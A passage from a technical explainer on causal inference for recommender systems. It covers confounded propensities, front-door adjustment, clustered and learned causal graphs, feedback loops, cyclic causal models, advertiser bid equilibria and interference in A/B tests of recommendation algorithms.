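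MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films, so it cannot be used to determine which model would serve users better. The Yahoo! and coat datasets include ratings of random items, and Jadidinejad and colleagues used them to compare many models. They scored each model separately within each level of promotion, then averaged the scores, weighting each level by its size. The resulting ranking of the models agreed with their ranking on random items better than the standard method's ranking did, with improvements of 14% for Yahoo! and 40% for the coats.

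But the levels of promotion were estimates. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, object that such work often assumes that propensities do not depend on the user, which is unlikely in a personalised system. To show what can go wrong, they simulate two groups of users and two items, one with broad appeal and one niche. In each group, 70% of users click on the broad item. Everyone in one group clicks on the niche item, and nobody in the other group does. The old policy uses each user's group to choose the item, but the analyst's log does not include the group. The analyst estimates each item's propensity by counting how often it appears.

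Suppose the groups are the same size and the old policy shows the less suitable item one time in ten. Nine in ten of the people who see the niche item are then fans, so its click rate in the log is 90%, but it would be 50% if everyone saw the item. Weighting by the counted propensities also gives 90%, so the analyst would wrongly prefer the niche item to the other item, which gets 70%. In this example, the estimate favours the right item only if the old policy shows the less suitable one more than 30% of the time. Jeunen and London drew two million samples for their simulation, so a shortage of data did not cause the errors.

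The usual checks on propensities don't detect the error. One compares the propensities with how often each item appears, but here the analyst calculated the propensities from those same frequencies, so they always match. Another checks that the weights average 1, but Jeunen and London prove that their expected average is 1 however strong the confounding is. In the example, each item makes up half the log, so for a policy that always shows the niche item, half the rows get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, which gives an average of 1. The size of the bias depends on the true propensities, which the analyst does not have.

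Public data have improved unevenly since 2021. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reports that the video dataset KuaiRand includes randomly inserted videos, which allow fairer tests. But the viewing histories a model would use as inputs still come from the ordinary recommended feed. In MIND, a news dataset, the recommender chose all the items shown. Yambda-5B does not supply propensities, so Matveev and colleagues trained a model to estimate them, and they acknowledge that the estimates introduce bias.

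*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives two practical reasons why companies don't record propensities. Calculating them takes a lot of computation when a catalogue is large, and many algorithms draw an item at random without working out its exact probability. For each choice, the paper proposes recording two things that take less computation: one item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was to be shown compared with the one it did show.

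For example, a holiday-rental site might shortlist two listings for a user and then pick one at random, recording the odds. The user's wealth may have influenced which two listings were shortlisted, but it can affect the final pick only through the recorded odds. An analyst can therefore use many such pairs to estimate whether a smiling host in the profile photo leads to more bookings, even if nobody recorded the users' wealth. The estimate includes the effect of anything that often accompanies a smiling photo, such as better-kept rooms. The site can use it to predict the effect of favouring such listings within the pairs its algorithm already shortlists, which is a narrower question than how a whole new policy would perform.

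## Drawing the causal graph or learning it from data

An operator that logs every input to its policy needs only a very small causal graph. Researchers with a public dataset and operators whose users also search and browse need a graph that covers why people see an item and why they respond to it. Some draw this graph from their own knowledge, and others try to learn it from data.

### Four graphs for one question

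A designer has to decide which variables to include, which arrows to draw and which to leave out. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Collaborative Filtering*, show how these decisions affect the estimate of one quantity, P(y | u, do(v)), the probability that user u likes item v if the service recommends it. They compare four graphs:

| Arrows in the graph | How to estimate the probability |
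|---|---|
| item → liking | use the item's overall popularity |
| item → liking, user → liking | fit the log with matrix factorisation or a similar model |
| the same, plus user → item | show items at random |
| the same, plus user → history → item | average over the histories the user might have had |

The second graph assumes that what the system shows does not depend on who the user is, which Xu and colleagues call unrealistic. Their own graph, the fourth, treats the user's history as a measured confounder, and they adjust for it with the back-door formula. Because each user has only one real history, Xu and colleagues create others by deleting or replacing a single item, and keep those for which the old system would still have recommended the same item.

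However, Xu and colleagues' graph has no arrow from history to liking, so holding the user fixed already blocks every back-door path, and averaging over histories does not change the answer. The adjustment matters only if history also affects liking directly, for example because people tire of thrillers after watching several. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their graph is not a "once-and-for-all solution", since real systems also involve item features and sponsored recommendations.

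### What data can test

An operator can read its own code to check the arrows into the item shown, such as the one from the device in the two-film example. The arrows into the user's response are harder to check because that response doesn't come from code.

Data can test some of a causal graph's assumptions. Suppose a graph has an arrow from a video's length to whether people finish it, another from finishing it to liking it, and no others. This graph implies that among people who finished, likes do not depend on length. If likes do depend on length in that group, the graph is wrong. But the data don't show whether length affects likes directly or whether a hidden factor, such as interest in the topic, affects both finishing and liking.

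Graphs with hidden factors can also make other kinds of predictions. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) gives an example with four recorded variables, in which a certain weighted average must be the same for every value of the first variable. But some graphs with hidden factors, including the one used for front-door adjustment, make no testable predictions.

### Front-door adjustment

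Front-door adjustment can estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder if the effect passes entirely through a recorded intermediate variable. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to online shops and video platforms, with clicks as one of the intermediate variables. The paper's main example of a hidden confounder is product quality. Higher quality raises both a product's price and its ratings, but a shopping platform can't inspect quality on a large scale.

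Here is an invented shop where half the products are expensive. Of the expensive products, 80% are of good quality, compared with 20% of the cheap ones. After a click, shoppers like 50% of the good products and 10% of the poor ones. The log does not record quality, so it shows only this:

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per display | 20% | 30% |
| Likes per click | 42% | 18% |
| Likes per display | 8.4% | 5.4% |

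A model trained on the last row would favour expensive products. The front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′),

where x is the price, m the click and y the like. The inner sum is a back-door adjustment for the effect of a click on liking, with price as the variable to adjust for. It gives 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 18% = 30%. Nobody can like a product without clicking on it, so the outer sum just multiplies this by the click rates. The result is 20% × 30% = 6% for a high price and 30% × 30% = 9% for a low one. A high price therefore reduces likes, although the log suggests the opposite.

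The formula works only if three kinds of arrow are missing from the graph. Price must have no effect on likes except through clicks. This condition fails if shoppers click first and then decide the product costs too much. No hidden factor may affect both price and clicks. No hidden factor may affect both clicks and likes, unless it influences one of them only through the price.

In the invented shop, the last two conditions mean that quality must not affect clicks. Suppose instead that better products attract more clicks, with click rates of 30% for good expensive products, 10% for poor expensive ones, 40% for good cheap ones and 20% for poor cheap ones. The true like rates are then 8% for a high price and 11% for a low one, but the formula gives 9.1% and 8.4%, which puts the prices in the wrong order. Nobody could detect this error from the log, because any table of prices, clicks and likes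 fits the front-door graph if the hidden link between price and likes is complicated enough.

Another of Zhu and colleagues' examples also casts doubt on the missing arrow from the hidden confounder to clicks. During the COVID-19 epidemic, more videos showed face masks, and users paid more attention to videos about the epidemic. Those users would presumably also have clicked on such videos more often, so the confounder would affect clicks as well as likes. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden intermediate variable would break their method, but consider it negligible if it affects all users alike, since recommenders aim to personalise.

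They tested their method on data from TikTok, Kwai and Taobao, where it outperformed every method they compared it with on 11 of 12 measures. But the test only measured how well it predicted later likes in ordinary logs. A model can improve at that without having the right graph, and they didn't change a price or a cover image to observe the effect.

*Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a product's fixed features, such as a laptop's brand, colour and memory, as the intermediate variable. This makes it more plausible to leave out one of the arrows, because a user's mood or the weather cannot change how much memory a laptop has. The method still assumes that the product affects the user only through the recorded features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, but they expect the remaining effect to be small if the features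 are well chosen.

The log also lacks the overlap that the formula requires. The formula combines each product with the features of other products, but the log never contains a laptop with another laptop's features. Xu and colleagues concede that the target is therefore not identifiable from the data. They handle the missing combinations with a neural network that generalises from similar products, so their estimate depends on the network as well as the graph.

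### Whether a graph must list every confounder

In *Deep Causal Reasoning for Recommendations*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2022) argue against using causal graphs. They point out that published graphs for recommenders differ drastically in their variables and arrows. They also argue that drawing a graph is "unavoidably subjective" and that nobody can test whether it includes every confounder or links them correctly. Their own method, Deep-Deconf, infers a substitute for the confounders from the items each user saw. It assumes, without testing, that no confounder affects only a single item, which they defend by arguing that catalogues are large.

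A graph does not need a separate node for every confounder, which is a good answer to that part of the objection. Evans shows that for a given set of recorded variables, a graph never needs more than a limited number of hidden ones, and that none of these needs an arrow into it. Because a hidden variable can be as complicated as necessary, one node can stand for a user's mood, income, upbringing and everything else the service does not record.

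Deciding which arrows to draw is harder. If unrecorded traits have arrows to both the item shown and the response, the log isn't enough to identify the effect, as in the camera shop example when interest is missing. An operator whose policy uses only logged inputs can safely leave out the direct arrow from unrecorded traits to the item shown. Front-door adjustment instead leaves out the arrow from those traits to the intermediate variable, and there is usually no code to prove this correct.

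### Grouping variables into clusters

Designers can also combine several recorded variables into a single node. Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, define graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. An arrow from one group to another means that some variable in the first affects some variable in the second, and the graph does not specify the relations within a group. They prove that the rules of do-calculus hold for these graphs. A designer could put all 62 item features of a video dataset into one node without knowing how they affect each other.

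Grouping variables into a single node rules out questions about the individual variables, because intervening on a cluster means setting all its variables at once (*From Local to Cluster*, 2026). If price, genre and cover image share a node, the graph can't show the effect of changing only the price.

Grouping variables can also make an effect unidentifiable when it is identifiable in the detailed graph. Suppose the film a service shows affects the user's mood, which a survey records, and an unrecorded bad day affects both the choice of film and the mood. The user's subscription plan affects the picture quality. In the detailed graph, the film has no effect on picture quality. If the designer groups mood and plan as "user traits", the new graph has a path from film to traits to picture quality, and a hidden factor that affects both film and traits. The film's effect on picture quality is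 then no longer identifiable.

Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, explain that as long as grouping creates no cycles, any effect identifiable in the grouped graph is also identifiable in the original. But an effect may be unidentifiable in the grouped graph only because of the grouping. They describe a class of groupings that avoid this problem for effects between variables outside the group. One condition is that every variable with an arrow into the group must have a path through the group to every variable the group affects. The film in the example has no such path to picture quality.

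Grouping variables can easily create cycles in a recommender's causal graph. Yesterday's viewing affects today's recommendations, which affect today's viewing, so putting all viewing into one node creates a cycle. Anand and colleagues exclude such groupings. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, 2025) extends the rules to allow them. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs* (Assaad, 2025) proves that do-calculus is complete for the effects of whole clusters in cluster graphs that allow cycles, provided that each cluster has more than one variable or an unknown size.

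A coarse graph can still be useful in practice. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, used a graph with only three recorded variables at the music service Spotify: the user and context, the track, and the outcome. They assumed that only some of a track's characteristics affect the outcome, and that the old recommendation policy had correlated the others with particular kinds of user. They trained the ranking model to keep what helped it predict the outcome, and penalised any information about the user in its description of the track.

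In an A/B test with millions of users, the new model increased track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%, although it had done no better than the old model on ordinary logs. Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that their recorded context almost surely leaves out some confounders, and they don't claim that the method can answer counterfactual questions. The test shows that a rough graph can lead to a better ranking model, but not that the graph is correct.

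### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Instead of drawing the arrows, researchers can try to infer them, which is called causal discovery. One approach tests which variables are independent of each other, and which become independent when a third is held fixed. Take three variables, A, B and C. If A and C are correlated but become independent once B is fixed, three graphs fit:

A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C.

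No amount of data on these three variables can show which graph is right, because all three allow exactly the same distributions. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. The collider A → B ← C differs because it makes A and C independent until we condition on B. These tests also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that no two effects happen to cancel out, unless the method allows for them.

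There are 25 possible graphs without cycles on three variables, and they fall into 11 groups that data of this kind can distinguish. Five variables have 29,281 possible graphs, and ten have more than four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸). Search methods can't try them all, so they have to use shortcuts. Choosing between graphs in the same group also takes outside knowledge. Time order often helps. For example, a video's length is set before anyone watches it, so it can affect whether someone finishes the video but not the reverse.

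### Learning from randomly shown videos

In *Causal Discovery in Recommender Systems*, Cavenaghi, Stella and Zanker (2024) applied this kind of knowledge to KuaiRand-Pure, an open dataset with about 1.2 million responses from 27,285 users to randomly recommended videos. The dataset has 30 user features, 62 item features and 12 kinds of feedback.

They removed encrypted user features, whose meaning nobody outside the company knows, and rare kinds of feedback, and sorted the remaining values into categories. They then put the variables into five ordered groups: user features, the tab where the video appeared, item features, item statistics and feedback. A variable could not cause anything in an earlier group, so feedback could not cause a video's length.

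Cavenaghi and colleagues searched for the graph by hill climbing, which adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, keeps changes that improve the graph's score, and stops when no single change improves it. The score rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. They learned 100 graphs this way and kept only the arrows that appeared in at least 90 of them.

In the resulting graph, only two item features, the video's length and its upload type, directly influenced feedback. The user features affected only the "hate" signal. Cavenaghi and colleagues conclude that a recommender that follows this graph should ignore the other recorded features, and contrast this with the trend toward larger models.

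That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An arrow that appears in 90 of 100 graphs is stable, but every run could repeat the same mistake. Choosing videos at random also does not randomise each of their features separately, so long videos may differ from short ones in ways that the dataset does not record. Cavenaghi and colleagues note that the available features usually miss part of an item's effect, and they did not run an experiment to check their graph. They say that no automatic test can guarantee that a graph is correct, and that establishing this takes expert debate together with observations or experiments.

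### Scaling up to hundreds of variables

Most earlier methods handled only dozens of variables. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning with Recommendation System*, learned graphs of how interest in one type of electronics leads to interest in another, with 591 product types from Walmart and 874 from Amazon. Instead of changing one arrow at a time, their method adjusts the strength of every possible arrow at once. To keep cycles out, it uses an equation from earlier work,

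trace(e^A) = d,

where A is the table of arrow strengths, none of them negative, and d is the number of variables. The trace adds up contributions from all the loops in the graph, so the equation holds only if there are none.

The method also has to account for the shop's own recommendations. A customer may buy a television cable because they bought a television earlier or because the shop recommended the cable, and the log does not record which. Xu and colleagues model both explanations and attribute a purchase more to the recommender when the customer's earlier purchases don't explain it.

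In one of three checks on the graphs, they measured how often the method ranked the customer's actual next product type ahead of 100 randomly chosen wrong types. It did so 26% of the time on the Amazon data, compared with 17% for the best alternative, and 27% compared with 25% on the Walmart data. This check tests prediction, and correlations without any causal meaning can also predict purchases. In another check, they printed the parts of the graphs around laptops and radios so that readers could judge them by common sense.

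Only the third check, a simulation, compared the learned graph with a known one. With 50 variables, the learned graph had about 53 missing, extra or reversed arrows, compared with 97 for the best competing method. But Xu and colleagues generated the true graph by keeping each possible arrow with a probability of 1%, which implies only about 12 to 25 true arrows. A graph with no arrows would have had fewer errors than the learned one. The same is true with 100 variables, where the method made about 158 errors and the true graph should have had at most about 100 arrows. The simulation shows an improvement over other methods, but it gives little reason to trust any particular arrow.

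### Recent methods and language models

Newer methods still rely on assumptions to choose between graphs. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) learns a separate graph for each user to find what affects their emotional state the next day. Its algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, can infer the direction of an arrow because it assumes that effects are linear, that random influences do not follow a bell curve and that there are no hidden confounders. According to the paper, linearity and the absence of hidden confounders may not hold for real users.

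*CausalRec* (2025) learns a graph of how a user's past actions lead to later ones and offers a proof that, under its assumptions, the data identify the graph. It uses the graph only to give more weight to some past actions, so that recommendations stay good even if a few arrows are wrong. This design is sensible, but it makes good recommendations weak evidence that the arrows are correct.

A language model can also propose a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables. Its suggestions would come from what people have written about similar variables, not from the log, so they would have the same role as Cavenaghi and colleagues' ordering of the KuaiRand variables. The suggestions could help choose between equivalent graphs, but confirming a plausible arrow would still require an experiment or other evidence. Encrypted features like KuaiRand's would give the model no meaningful names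 to work from.

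## Feedback loops between users and the system

People who draw a causal graph, or learn one from data, usually rule out cycles. But a recommender that retrains on its own logs forms a cycle if the graph has one node each for the recommendations, the viewing and the trained model. The recommendations affect what users watch, the viewing data trains the model, and the model produces the next recommendations.

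A feedback loop conflicts with Pearl's method, which computes the causes in a causal model before their effects. In a cycle, no variable comes first. To work out the recommendations, an analyst needs the recommendation model, which depends on what users watch, which depends on the recommendations. Setting the recommendations with do(x) would cut the loop, but the analyst may want to know how the loop would have run.

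### One copy per time step

The standard way to remove the cycle is to give each variable a separate copy for each time step. Monday's recommendations affect what users watch on Monday, which affects the model the service trains that night, which affects Tuesday's recommendations. No arrow points back in time, so the graph has no cycle. Bottou and colleagues apply this to Bing by linking copies of their model of a single page. The ads on one page and the user's clicks on them affect the intent behind that user's next query. Arrows could also run from the clicks an advertiser pays for to the advertiser's later bids.

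The unrolled graph is more realistic but much harder to use, because statistical estimates need repeated trials. In a graph of everything the site ever served, each page can affect later ones, so the whole history is only one trial. The isolation assumption restores separate trials by removing the arrows between pages, but long-run questions are about the effects those arrows represent.

The difference in time scales adds to the problem. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each one slightly changes the goodwill of one user and a few advertisers. These changes take weeks to add up to a measurable effect. Bottou and colleagues consider it relatively easy to model all the auctions in one user's 30-minute session together, but practically impossible to do so for several weeks of auctions.

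Reweighting a log quickly becomes harder as the sequence of choices gets longer, because the weights for successive choices multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each logged choice, the weight is 2 for one page, about 1,000 for a sequence of ten pages and more than a billion for thirty.

An analyst can learn more from one long history by assuming that the same equations hold at every step. Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from the results of their actions, usually makes this assumption and describes each step by a state that depends on the previous state and action. Bottou and colleagues note that this helps greatly if the recorded sequence is long compared with the number of possible states. For a recommender, however, the state would have to include everything from the past that still matters, such as what users remember and what the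 model has learned, so hardly any state would occur twice.

### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, use the unrolled graph for a narrower purpose, to stop past recommendations from distorting what the model learns about users. In their example, one user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first shows both users a drama, and both rate it highly. The system therefore keeps showing them dramas and wrongly infers that they have the same taste.

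Their graph has four kinds of variable. At step t the system makes recommendations Aₜ, and users respond with ratings Rₜ. The system then fits its estimates of users' preferences, Θ̂ₜ, to all the data so far, and these estimates determine the next recommendations, Aₜ₊₁. Users' true preferences, Θ, affect the ratings at every step. This creates back-door paths such as

A₂ ← Θ̂₁ ← R₁ ← Θ → R₂.

True preferences shaped the first ratings, which shaped the estimates, which shaped the second round of recommendations. Nobody can observe Θ, but every such path runs through Θ̂₁, which the system computed itself. Holding these estimates fixed therefore blocks the paths, and the back-door formula gives the paper's main lemma:

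P(Rₛ | do(Aₛ = a)) = ∫ P(Rₛ | Aₛ = a, Θ̂ₛ₋₁) P(Θ̂ₛ₋₁) dΘ̂ₛ₋₁.

This is the usual adjustment for the policy's inputs, repeated at each step. In a second lemma, Krauth and colleagues state that ratings from different steps are independent under interventions, so a model can learn from all the steps as if they were separate trials. This requires users' true preferences to be fixed. If preferences were random, a user's ratings would be dependent across steps even under random recommendations.

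Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), an algorithm by Krauth and colleagues, changes only how much each logged rating counts when the model retrains. If the system can recommend any item at any step, each rating's weight is the usual inverse propensity weight, with propensities that depend on the system's estimates at the time.

Many services never recommend the same film to a user twice, so a film's probability drops to zero once it has appeared and overlap fails. CAFL then borrows the rating from the step when the film did appear. In the simplest case, the system chooses one pair of user and film at each step, without repeats, from N possible pairs. After t steps, a pair that the system chose at step s with probability P gets the weight

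N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P].

The term t − s makes up for the later steps, when the pair was no longer available. For example, with 100 pairs and 50 steps, a pair chosen at random at step 10 (P = 1/91) has a weight of 100, the same as every other randomly chosen pair. The weight is about 47 if the system strongly favoured the pair (P = 0.2), and about 350 if the pair was unlikely to be chosen (P = 0.002).

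The proof needs three assumptions:

- Recommending a film to a user does not affect other users' ratings, or that user's ratings of other films, in the same step.
- The effect of a recommendation on a rating is the same at every step.
- Every pair of user and film had some chance of appearing at some step.

Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only in simulations. In two simulated services, one built from MovieLens ratings, CAFL predicted ratings better than a model retrained without correction, though usually not as well as one trained on randomly chosen items. In a third simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, its mean squared error was 1.82, compared with 2.00 without correction and 1.90 for the best earlier method.

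In the MovieLens simulation, CAFL made different users' recommendations less similar. In the other simulation, both CAFL and learning from random items made them more similar than the uncorrected model did. Feedback loops therefore do not always push users toward the same items.

CAFL can help a service learn what its users like, but it does not predict how a new policy would change their preferences, because its graph has no arrow from recommendations to later preferences. If someone comes to like thrillers because the service keeps showing them, the effect of a recommendation changes between steps, which violates the second assumption. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting preferences vary with time, but this alone would not show how preferences would have varied under different recommendations.

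### A graph with loops

*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) includes the feedback loops in its causal graph. The nodes are the user, the user's history, the item shown and whether the user likes it. History affects which item is shown and whether the user likes it, and both then become part of the history. The earlier *Causal Collaborative Filtering* had no arrow from history to whether the user likes the item.

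Xu and colleagues use this loop to work out when a user ends up in an echo chamber, meaning the user sees only one kind of item. They assume the system groups the user's last few items and recommends only from those groups. If the user accepts every recommendation, a group that drops out of the recent history can never return, and eventually only one group remains. Any group can return if the user sometimes chooses items the system didn't recommend.

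Suppose there are two genres, and the system picks at random between the genres that appear in the user's last three films. A user whose last film was a drama and whose previous one was an action film will watch six more films, on average, before all three recent films belong to one genre. From then on, the system recommends only that genre. If the user ignores the recommendations one time in ten and picks a genre at random, getting out takes 20 films on average. The trap follows almost directly from the assumption that the system never explores, and a policy that sometimes recommended the other genre would also let the user out.

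Xu and colleagues estimate whether a user will like an item by unfolding the graph into time steps and applying the back-door formula, so they do not need a theory of cycles. As in *Causal Collaborative Filtering*, they average over real and invented histories. In the main experiments, they invent nine histories for each real one. In each invented history, the user reacts differently to the last recommendation or chooses something very unlike it. The real history gets a weight of 30%, and the invented ones share the other 70%.

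The researchers chose these weights, which the log does not determine. A service that knows a user's history could hold it fixed, so the invented histories are mainly useful in practice for making recommendations more varied.

The experiments used logs from MovieLens and Amazon and measured how much the diversity of recommendations changed between periods. For one recommendation model on MovieLens, the method reduced this change from 0.996 to 0.743 with little loss of accuracy. For another, it reduced the change only from 2.120 to 2.111, while inverse propensity weighting reduced it to 1.779. The people in these logs never saw the new recommendations, so the experiments could not show how their later behaviour would have fed back into the system.

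### When a cycle has a solution

A cyclic graph can also describe where a loop settles, without showing the steps in between. Let x be the share of thrillers among the films a service shows to a user, and y the share among the films the user watches. Suppose that

x = 0.25 + 0.5y

y = 0.1 + 0.5x.

The only solution is x = 40% and y = 30%. Suppose the service then promotes thrillers by changing the first equation to x = 0.40 + 0.5y. If the user's viewing stayed at 30%, the share shown would rise to 55%. But the user watches more thrillers and the service responds by showing more, so in the long run x settles at 60% and y at 40%.

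Some loops never settle. If the service reacted four times as strongly to viewing, with x = 0.25 + 2y, the two equations would have no solution, and the share of thrillers would climb each round until the service showed nothing else. With x = 2y − 0.2, every value of x would be a solution, and the equations would not determine which one the service reached.

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, developed a general theory of such models. An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for given values of its background variables, but a cyclic model may have none or many. Even if it has exactly one, an intervention can destroy it. An earlier version of the theory, by Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, includes this example, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are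 random:

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃.

Here x₃ cancels the effect of x₁ on x₂, which stops the loop between x₁ and x₂ from reinforcing itself. Setting x₃ to 1 removes this cancellation, and the first two equations then require x₁ = x₁ + 1 + e₁ + e₂, which is almost never true. In a recommender, x₃ could be the output of a diversity rule that shows fewer thrillers to people who watch a lot of them. If an analyst used do(x) to fix that output, the model might no longer have a solution.

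Bongers and colleagues identify a class of models, which they call simple, that don't have these problems. In a simple model, the equations for any subset of the variables have exactly one solution, whatever values the other variables take. The original thriller model meets this condition. Every intervention and counterfactual in a simple model has a single well-defined distribution, and the model remains simple after any do(x). Versions of do-calculus also apply, with a stricter rule for reading independence from the graph.

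In *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) prove that a model is simple if each round of its equations brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. In the original thriller model, each round at least halves the distance between any two states. The guarantee still holds after interventions that add a constant to an equation or multiply it by a number between −1 and 1. Promoting thrillers was such an intervention because it added 0.15 to the service's equation and left the loop running. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) studies finite models that may have no solution or several.

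This theory can handle large changes, and even changing tastes, if someone can write down the right equations. For a real recommender, those equations must describe how users respond, which nobody knows. A solution also doesn't show how long the system takes to settle, and a service that keeps changing its models and catalogue may never settle.

### How advertisers would change their bids

Bottou and colleagues propose a way to study how a small change affects a system in equilibrium without writing down all the equilibrium's equations. They ask how the ad engine would have performed if one of its settings had been slightly different and advertisers had already adjusted their bids before data collection began. They borrow the method from physics, where a quasi-static change is slow enough that the system stays in equilibrium throughout. They treat the bids as adjustable parameters instead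 of variables in the graph, because data from a feedback system in equilibrium often show patterns of independence that no acyclic graph can represent.

The method assumes that advertisers choose the bids that earn them the most. For one advertiser, let b be the bid, Y the expected number of clicks, Z their expected total cost and V the value of a click. The advertiser's profit is VY − Z. If the bid is already the best one, and is neither zero nor the maximum allowed, raising or lowering it slightly gains nothing, so

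V · ∂Y/∂b = ∂Z/∂b, which gives V = (∂Z/∂b) / (∂Y/∂b).

The paper's preprint inverts this last ratio, giving clicks per dollar instead of dollars per click. Suppose that raising a bid by ten cents would bring in 20 more clicks a day and cost $30 more. Each extra click would cost $1.50. If the advertiser valued a click at more than that, they would already have raised the bid, and if they valued it at less, they would have lowered it. A click must therefore be worth about $1.50 to them.

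To estimate these slopes, the engine would have to vary the bids at random, but advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they made. Bottou and colleagues vary the click estimates instead. The engine ranks ads by bid times click estimate, so for a $2 bid with a 10% estimate, raising the estimate to 11% gives the same rank-score, and the same page, as raising the bid to $2.20. The engine can then charge prices based on the real bids, while the analyst uses the data as if the bids had changed.

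The next step is to find how the bids would move. With a single advertiser, the condition for the best bid must hold both before and after the change in θ, so

(V · ∂²Y/∂b∂θ − ∂²Z/∂b∂θ) dθ + (V · ∂²Y/∂b² − ∂²Z/∂b²) db = 0.

Solving this gives the change in the bid, db. With many advertisers, each one has an equation like this, with an extra term for every rival's bid, and the analyst solves all the equations together. If the bid of advertiser a changes by Ξₐ for each unit of θ, then any average M that the engine cares about, such as revenue per page, changes by

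dM = (∂M/∂θ + Σₐ Ξₐ · ∂M/∂bₐ) dθ.

The first term is the fixed-behaviour effect, and the sum adds the effect of the new bids. Suppose a small change in a setting would raise revenue by $500 a day if bids stayed the same. If advertisers responded by lowering their bids by 2%, and each 1% reduction cost the engine $300 a day, the change would lose $100 a day overall.

Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers are unlikely to have all the information that this model assumes. They argue that the most active advertisers have probably tried small variations and settled on bids that work well, so the condition should roughly hold for them. The method cannot estimate the value of a click to an advertiser whose bid is too low for the ad to appear. If an advertiser bids so high that a small change in the bid affects neither clicks nor cost, the analyst can find only a lower bound on that value,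 by capping the bid. The calculation also leaves out advertisers who are not bidding now but would start after the change.

The calculation becomes unreliable when the equations barely determine the bids. This can happen when some advertisers can't find a bid that gives them a satisfactory return, because what they do next then depends on factors outside the model. Bottou and colleagues suggest extending the method to users, with experiments that show how people respond to better or worse ads. They say this wider programme is not yet fully realised, and they do not test the bid calculation on Bing's data.

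### Shifting tastes and lasting effects

The equilibrium method relies on slopes at the current settings, so it gives little guidance about a large change such as doubling the number of ads. Shifting tastes are a problem even for small changes, because their effect depends on how users react. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates people whose opinions respond to the recommendations they click on and to the people they know. When the system kept the same recommendation policy, opinions moved substantially toward the recommendations. But if users clicked less as their opinions drifted, those opinions ended up close to where social influence alone would have taken them.

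An experiment on a large short-video platform shows how long the effects of a temporary change can last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign intended to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. It did this for randomly chosen users and compared them with a control group.

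During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues explain this through the feedback loop. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it collected too little evidence to change its policy. The campaign forced it to explore, users responded well, and the system learned to recommend more of the same kind of content. Logs from before the campaign would have been a poor basis for predicting this because they contained so little of that evidence.

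Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the lasting increase. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the system's learning and how much from users' new habits. People who got used to watching at 2 a.m. might have continued even if the model had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues favour the system's learning as the explanation because treated users' feeds changed after the campaign, and they also compare users who had seen different amounts of celebrity content before it. But new habits would also change a user's feed, because the system learns from them.

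## Randomised experiments on a system that learns from all its users

An A/B test, such as the one on the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed, needs no causal graph, because random assignment handles both recorded and unrecorded confounders. A test that compares two recommendation algorithms can still give the wrong answer, because data from both groups of users usually go into the same training log. If the new algorithm's users generate useful data, the old algorithm trains on those data too, and its users get better recommendations than they would have had without the test. This is a form of interference, where one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. It breaks the isolation assumption, and adding users to the test does not remove it.

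### The effect of a full launch

An operator deciding whether to launch an algorithm wants to compare two situations, and in each of them everyone gets the same algorithm:

τ = average over users i of [Yᵢ(everyone gets the new algorithm) − Yᵢ(everyone gets the old one)].

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, define the total treatment effect as the difference in average outcomes between giving every user one algorithm and giving every user the other. In their model, a user's outcome depends on the algorithm assigned to that user and on its training data, which dep
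 on the algorithms assigned to everyone else. An ordinary experiment reveals one of the two outcomes for each user, but this one reveals neither, because a mixture of the two algorithms generates the log throughout the test.

Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should count what an algorithm gains by learning from its own users, since that feedback loop would also operate after a launch and so isn't a source of bias. The test should exclude what each algorithm gains by learning from the other's users.

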